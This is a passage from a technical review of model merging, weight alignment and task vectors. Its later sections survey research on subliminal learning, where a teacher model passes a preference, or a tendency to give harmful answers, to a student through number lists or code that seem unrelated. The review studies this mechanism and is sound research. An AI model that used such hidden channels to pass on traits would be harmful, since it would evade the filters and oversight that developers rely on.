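| Alignment | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, GPT-2 on books |
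|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier vanished for the image models but not for the language models. There, a barrier of 0.41 means a perplexity about 50% higher than the originals' average. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

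The weight-matching row is the best evidence that the weights themselves are similar. Weight matching uses neither the data nor the loss, yet it removed almost four fifths of the barrier on CIFAR-10. Learned matching then kept nearly the same reorderings and mostly made small changes to the rotation. Because learned matching optimises the midpoint directly, its success on one pair may not show that the networks had anything in common beforehand. Applying it to a trained network and an unrelated one would be a useful control.

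Another test aligns two networks with a third and checks whether this also removes the barrier between those two, as it should if all three share a basin. Theus and colleagues cite an analysis by Ito, Yamada and Kumagai which found that weight matching does better on this test than an alignment trained on the loss. The analysis also found that weight matching mainly aligns the dominant directions of each weight matrix, so the remaining directions may still differ.

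### Different data and larger models

Most of these experiments compared networks trained on the same data. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) used publicly released models, many trained on different data. Its version of learned matching adjusts both networks instead of only one. It also learns the symmetries inside attention heads, but keeps the order of heads and neurons that weight matching found.

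| Pair of models | Training data | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base image classifiers | ImageNet-21k then ImageNet-1k; ImageNet-1k only | 6.57 | 0.82 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | The Pile; the Pile without duplicates | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | The Pile; the Pile without duplicates | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile | 7.50 | 0.55 |
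| OLMo, 7 billion | Two released training runs | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Removing duplicates from the Pile, a large collection of text, changes it only moderately. The 1.8-billion-parameter pair is a stronger test because the two models learned from separately compiled collections. After alignment, the midpoint between their weights had a perplexity of 26.7, compared with 27,900 without alignment and 15.7 and 15.0 for the original models. Alignment therefore helped greatly, but the models are clearly not interchangeable. The barrier was also higher than for Pythia models of similar size, but this may not be due to the data alone, since the architectures differ too.

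OLMo's high barrier shows that scale alone does not guarantee a good match. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all matter. The search may also have missed the best alignment. Li and Shen prove that adjusting both networks allows no alignments that adjusting one does not, yet adjusting both lowered the barrier for the 160-million-parameter Pythia pair from 0.27 to 0.18. The barrier found by an alignment method is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier.

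The low Pythia barriers are less impressive than they look, because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other WikiText articles. The two largest Pythia networks had perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0. A tenth of the way along the path between them, alignment lowered the perplexity from 16.2 to 9.7, which is better than either original, so learning the alignment probably adapted the mixed networks to WikiText. The aligned midpoint's perplexity of 15.7 is 20% higher than the originals' but 62% higher than that 9.7.

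The merged models also perform worse on other tasks. For the Pythia pair with one billion parameters, the original model answered 83.9% of science questions from the SciQ test correctly, and the merged one answered 64.4%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%. Among image models, even the largest merged pair dropped to 69.4% accuracy on ImageNet at its worst point, compared with 85.8% and 83.0% for the originals.

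Li and Shen's results give reasons to doubt their conclusion that representational convergence may extend to the weights, in line with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Weight matching had worked well for the small models of Theus and colleagues, but it barely helped here. It lowered the ViT-Base barrier from 6.57 to 6.50 and raised the barrier for the one-billion-parameter Pythia pair from 4.60 to 4.75. Nearly all the improvement came from training the alignment on the loss, and this training can adjust about 2.1 million numbers in the rotation of that Pythia model's residual stream alone.

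### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks (experts) and a gate that sets how much each one contributes for a given input. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the function unchanged. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches the experts first and then the neurons inside each matched pair. It compares experts by either their gate weights or a summary of their internal weights that does not depend on neuron order.

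With four experts there are 24 possible orders, so the researchers could check them all. On average, the order their method chose ranked between second and fifth best. After matching, they found low-loss paths in image models and GPT-2 models, with data sets as large as ImageNet and the One Billion Word collection.

However, these networks were not independent, because Tran and colleagues inserted new, randomly initialised expert layers into a transformer and trained only those layers. Every pair therefore shared the rest of the network. The shared layers fixed the coordinates of the residual stream, which removed much of the difficulty that Theus and colleagues faced. The result shows that separately trained expert layers can line up within one shared network, but it doesn't show that whole mixture-of-experts models line up when trained separately.

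### Low barriers without similar weights

Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks don't need to be aligned before their weights are averaged. They averaged the weights of separately trained networks, leaving the neurons in their original order, and measured how far the averaged network's accuracy fell below the mean accuracy of the originals.

| Network and data | Width, relative to standard | Drop without alignment (points) | Drop with weight matching (points) |
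|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST clothing | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Even putting the neurons in a random order before averaging did little harm. The explanation is nearly the opposite of wide networks converging on the same weights without any help.

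Suppose a network has four hidden neurons. One training run uses the first two to compute x, and another uses the last two, with all other weights at zero. Averaging the two networks halves every weight, so each pair of neurons contributes x/4 without interfering with the other, and the output is x/2. In a classifier, halving all the scores doesn't change which label scores highest, and rescaling them restores the loss. The barrier is then close to zero, although no weight is nonzero in both networks.

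In general, if two networks do not interfere, layer ℓ of the merged network holds

(1 − t)^ℓ × (layer ℓ of A) + t^ℓ × (layer ℓ of B)

so the merged network behaves like an ensemble that averages the two networks' scores. Ito and colleagues confirmed that this becomes more accurate as width increases. Few neurons in their wide networks had large inputs, and those neurons overlapped little between training runs. One network's weights also barely responded to the other's activations.

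The effect depends on strong weight decay, which encourages networks to use few directions. When the researchers reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Their main experiments used small images, so the effect may not occur in large language models. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) uses the same idea to merge pretrained models, so that each model's computations run almost independently in the merged network.

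This weakens the case for Entezari's conjecture as an account of shared weights. A low barrier between very wide networks can mean either that their weights match or that the networks are wide enough not to interfere with each other when averaged. Narrower networks provide more informative evidence. Averaging them without alignment fails, so a lower barrier after weight matching suggests that their weights correspond.

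Adnan and colleagues ran a test that does not rely on averaging. They removed 80% to 97% of a trained network's connections, then used the pattern of remaining connections to train a second network from a different random start. The second network was more accurate if they first reordered the pattern to match its neurons, and the advantage was largest when few connections remained. There would be no reason to expect this if the two networks merely avoided interfering with each other. The result suggests that similar connections matter in both networks, though not that they have the same strengths. The method worked poorly from a fully random start, so they had to begin from a point partway through the second network's ordinary training.

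### Giving neurons fixed roles

If the random start decides which neuron learns which feature, changing the architecture might make the assignment consistent. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with the fixed random weights described earlier, which can raise the loss when neurons swap roles. These weights were the same in every training run, so each feature should end up in the same neuron each time.

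This worked when the fixed weights were large. The researchers could average fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits without aligning them, and to some extent ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, even the best reordering of the neurons they could find barely improved the match between runs. When they set the fixed weights to zero but still removed some connections, the barrier remained high until they aligned the networks.

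In experiments on artificial data, averaging two networks with large fixed weights reduced accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two dimensions, 15.7 points with eight dimensions and 6.1 points with 32.

These experiments show that differences in neuron order are an obstacle to averaging, since removing them in advance helps. But they don't show that ordinary networks converge on the same weights, because the two networks shared large fixed weights from the start. The method also has a drawback. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the fixed weights dominate, a two-layer network stays close to one with random features and cannot approximate certain functions well.

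### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes a different claim, that networks with the same architecture have weights close to one low-dimensional subspace in each layer, even when they are trained on unrelated tasks. The paper examines more than 1,200 models, including about 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers, 200 GPT-2 models and 50 LLaMA3-8B models.

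The method stacks the same layer's weights from many models, subtracts the average, and searches for the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. It then describes each model by its coordinates along those directions. In several collections of models, a few directions captured most of the variation, far fewer than would be needed if the models' weights were unrelated.

Sharing a subspace is a much weaker condition than sharing weights. The two-neuron network has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), and its swapped copy has the same weights with opposite signs. Both lie on one line through zero, so they share a one-dimensional subspace, but averaging them makes every weight zero, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input. Finding hundreds of models near one small subspace would be more surprising, but their weights could still differ greatly within it.

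Many of the models also started from the same base model. An adapter is a small set of changes to an existing model's weights, and all 500 Mistral adapters, about 40% of the collection, modify the same one. The 50 LLaMA3-8B models almost certainly share a base too, because training a model of that size 50 times from scratch would be extremely expensive, although Kaushik and colleagues describe them as having different initialisations. Subtracting the average largely removes the base model's own weights. But models fine-tuned from the same base still start at the same point in weight space, with the same neurons in the same roles, so similar directions of change are not evidence that independent training runs converge.

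The researchers report similar patterns in networks trained from scratch, including ResNet-50. These are the relevant cases, but their neurons may be in different orders. The third input to a hidden layer may come from an edge detector in one training run and a colour detector in another. The procedure assumes that the weights are already aligned. If they aren't, it could find only those patterns in the hidden layers that don't depend on neuron order.

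Kaushik and colleagues also prove that if the tasks have a dominant shared subspace, learning more tasks, and learning each one more accurately, gives a better estimate of that subspace. They state that the theorem does not show that a low-dimensional shared subspace exists. The theorem's link between functions and weights applies best to models fine-tuned from one base, because it assumes that every model stays close enough to the same starting weights for its outputs to change linearly with its weights.

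## Which methods need shared weights and not only shared representations?

Methods that average or add weights need models with a common starting point, usually the same pretrained model, because a change to one weight has its intended effect in another model only if the neurons it connects have the same roles in both. Methods that only read or change representations can work across separately trained models. Researchers can fit a linear map between two models' representations and use it to stitch their layers together, or to move a steering vector or a probe (a linear classifier that reads some property from a representation) from one model to the other.

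Subliminal learning is a less obvious case. One model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, and this works far better when both models start from the same base model.

### Splitting one training run in two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two networks must share for averaging their weights to work. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies and trained both to the end. The copies saw the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. The researchers counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rate on the straight line between their final weights never rose more than 2 percentage points above the copies' average.

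| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split before any training had identical starting weights, yet in every network except LeNet, the error rate between them rose to the level of random guessing. The percentages in the table are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 needed more shared training to become stable, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point tested.

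Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart. To test whether this was the explanation, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, and the results were almost identical. The state of the network at the split therefore matters more than the remaining training time.

Stitching, by contrast, works well even for CIFAR-10 classifiers with *different* random starts. Networks' representations can therefore be similar enough to stitch, even though a shared random start is not enough to make averaging their weights work. Frankle and colleagues did not try reordering the neurons before averaging, so part of the barrier may come from neurons that took on different roles after the split.

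### Averaging and adding fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific data set. Two models fine-tuned from one base are like copies that split very late in training, but they may learn different tasks, a case Frankle and colleagues did not test.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

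τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding τ to another model is meant to give it the same skill, and subtracting τ is meant to remove it. Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base gives

θ_base + (τ₁ + τ₂)/2

so the base stays intact and each change has half its original strength. If the models have different bases, averaging them also averages the bases, which often ruins both.

The two-neuron network computes relu(x) − relu(−x), so its output weights are (1, −1). Suppose fine-tuning changes these weights to (2, −1), which doubles the output for positive inputs. The task vector is then (1, 0) for the output weights and zero elsewhere. Another copy is fine-tuned to double its output for negative inputs, which gives the task vector (0, −1). Adding both task vectors to the base gives output weights of (2, −2), so the network computes 2x and doubles its output for both positive and negative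 inputs.

The base's swapped copy also computes x but has the output weights (−1, 1). Adding the first task vector gives (0, 1). The network still outputs x for positive inputs, so it has not learned the new skill, and it now outputs 0 for negative inputs. Swapping the task vector's entries before adding it would have fixed both problems.

### Moving a task vector to a different base

Real models need a more complicated repair. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) reports that ordinary task vectors fail between models with different pretraining, and rotates them to fit the second model. Suppose the second model's vectors are rotated copies of the first's, h′ = Qh, and T is a change to a weight matrix that reads from this space and writes back to it. The matching change in the second model is

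T′ = QTQᵀ

Here Qᵀ converts the second model's vector to the first model's coordinates, T acts on it, and Q converts the result back. With a few labelled examples, some of the rotated task vectors performed nearly as well as few-shot fine-tuning of the full model. The benefit is modest, because anyone could use the same examples to fine-tune the second model directly.

*Gradient-Sign Masking* also uses a small labelled set, but only to compute the second model's gradients. It then drops the task vector entries whose signs conflict with those gradients. In the two-neuron example, this would prevent the damage to negative inputs, but it would not move the useful change to the correct neuron.

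Other methods avoid training. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) notes that most methods for merging models require task vectors from the same pretrained model. It aligns two coordinate systems for each update, since a weight matrix reads from one space and writes to another. Models of different widths have no entry-by-entry match between their weights. For these, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) tries to reproduce the update's effect on the representations instead of the update itself. According to *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026), both methods use Procrustes fitting.

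A task vector therefore requires matching coordinates. A shared base provides them automatically, but similar representations can sometimes provide them without one. Even a perfect map between representations would not guarantee that the task vector works, because two networks can compute the step from one matching layer to the next differently.

### A preference for owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed responses that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls.

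According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), such students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that gave malicious answers became more likely to give harmful answers. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, against 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher.

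The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. This is evidence that the numbers didn't contain recognisable references to the trait, because an ordinary reference to owls should also have affected another capable model. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects that inadequate filtering left such references in. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

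### The one-step argument

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, present a short version. Let both models start with the weights θ₀, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the Jacobian that records how fast the outputs on the unrelated data change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

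ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with the teacher's change is

Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs the student copies. If Δ was a small gradient step that reduced some loss, such as one that penalizes not preferring owls, the student's step also reduces that loss.

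For example, suppose a teacher and a student both start with two weights, a = 1 and b = 1. Each model's output on number prompts is a + b, and b also sets its preference for owls. Raising the teacher's b to 1.2 raises its output to 2.2. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights by 0.1, so its b becomes 1.1 and its preference for owls increases too. If the output were a − b instead, training would lower the student's a by 0.1 and raise its b by 0.1, so its preference for owls would still increase.

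A student that starts with a = 2 and b = 1 has an output of 3. Training it to match the teacher's 2.2 lowers both weights by 0.4, so b falls to 0.6. The student's preference for owls decreases even though the teacher's increased, because the difference between their starting points outweighs the effect of the teacher's change.

The argument covers only the first step because, as Zhang and Chen explain, later steps start from different weights, where J has changed. In their experiments with small networks, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, but only up to a point, after which they learned less.

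### Learning digits from noise

The clearest tests use handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave a network ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, on the digit outputs only. They then trained a second copy, the student, from the same random starting weights to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a label, but it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly over 100 random starts.

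At each step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this small shared component from every update, accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the one-step argument still works over many steps, at least in small networks.

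In a similar experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues measured 75.2% accuracy when teacher and student started from the same random weights and 9.5% when they did not. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The student's final digit weights get no training signal, so they stay at their random starting values. With a different start, the student gets no information about which output stands for which digit, even if its hidden layers learn to separate the digits perfectly. A language model has already learned which output stands for the word "owl", so a different starting point may be less of an obstacle.

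Starting from the same weights is not always enough, either. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and clothing, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images picked up 41% of this confusion in a narrow, fully connected network, and almost none in two small convolutional networks.

### Students with a different base

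In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights never changed, because its preference came from an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector. Removing this vector while the teacher generated numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half the trait. Adding a constant vector to a layer has the same effect as changing its biases, so something like the one-step argument may still apply.

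This also suggests why a different base model is a problem even when representations agree up to a linear map. A researcher who has the steering vector can use such a map to carry it to another model. But the student is trained only on numbers, and the vector's side effects on those numbers depend on the details of the teacher's weights. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own steering vectors helped it predict numbers it had generated under the same influence, while the corresponding vectors in OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

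Skills, like animal preferences, can fail to transfer between different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of this skill to a student with the same base through answers to ordinary instructions. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it was capable of learning the skill.

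The conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are required now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from the students in controlled ways. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

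| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
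| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row of the table, more students beat all the controls than expected by chance, so no single shared property is necessary for transfer. But the effect was usually far weaker between different models. The table also overstates the typical gain because it excludes runs that did not beat the controls. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

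The second row resembles Frankle and colleagues' split before any training, since the models started from the same random weights but saw their data in different orders. The median gain fell from 35.3 points to 6.0, so strong transfer seems to depend on sharing the trained weights, not just the initial ones.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the student can learn the preference directly. When the researchers excluded animal names in one test between two sizes of Pythia, transfer from the smaller model to the larger one almost disappeared.

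In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found weak transfer across bases. However, their main results show that such failures may partly reflect how researchers train the student. Even with a shared base, a student named cats in only 3% of answers when fine-tuning could change all its weights without restriction, but in 87% when it could make only a very restricted kind of change. Feng and colleagues also discuss experiments in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary text. Readers can often find subtle traces of the preference in that text, so these experiments do not show that meaningless data can transfer preferences across bases.

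### What each method requires

The table lists what two models need to share for each method, and what researchers can do when the models have different bases.

| Method | What the models need to share | With different bases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Representations that match up to a linear map on the relevant inputs | Fit the map and convert the probe |
| Steering vector | The same, plus similar effects on the output | Fit the map on relevant prompts and convert the vector |
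| Stitched layer | Information that the upper layers can use after a simple map | Train the stitching layer |
| Averaged weights | A straight path of low loss between their weights | Align the weights first, often with some loss of performance |
| Task vector | The same base, or matching coordinates for the changed weights | Reorder, rotate or filter the task vector |
| Subliminal transfer | For strong transfer, usually the same trained base | Expect weak or no transfer from unrelated data |
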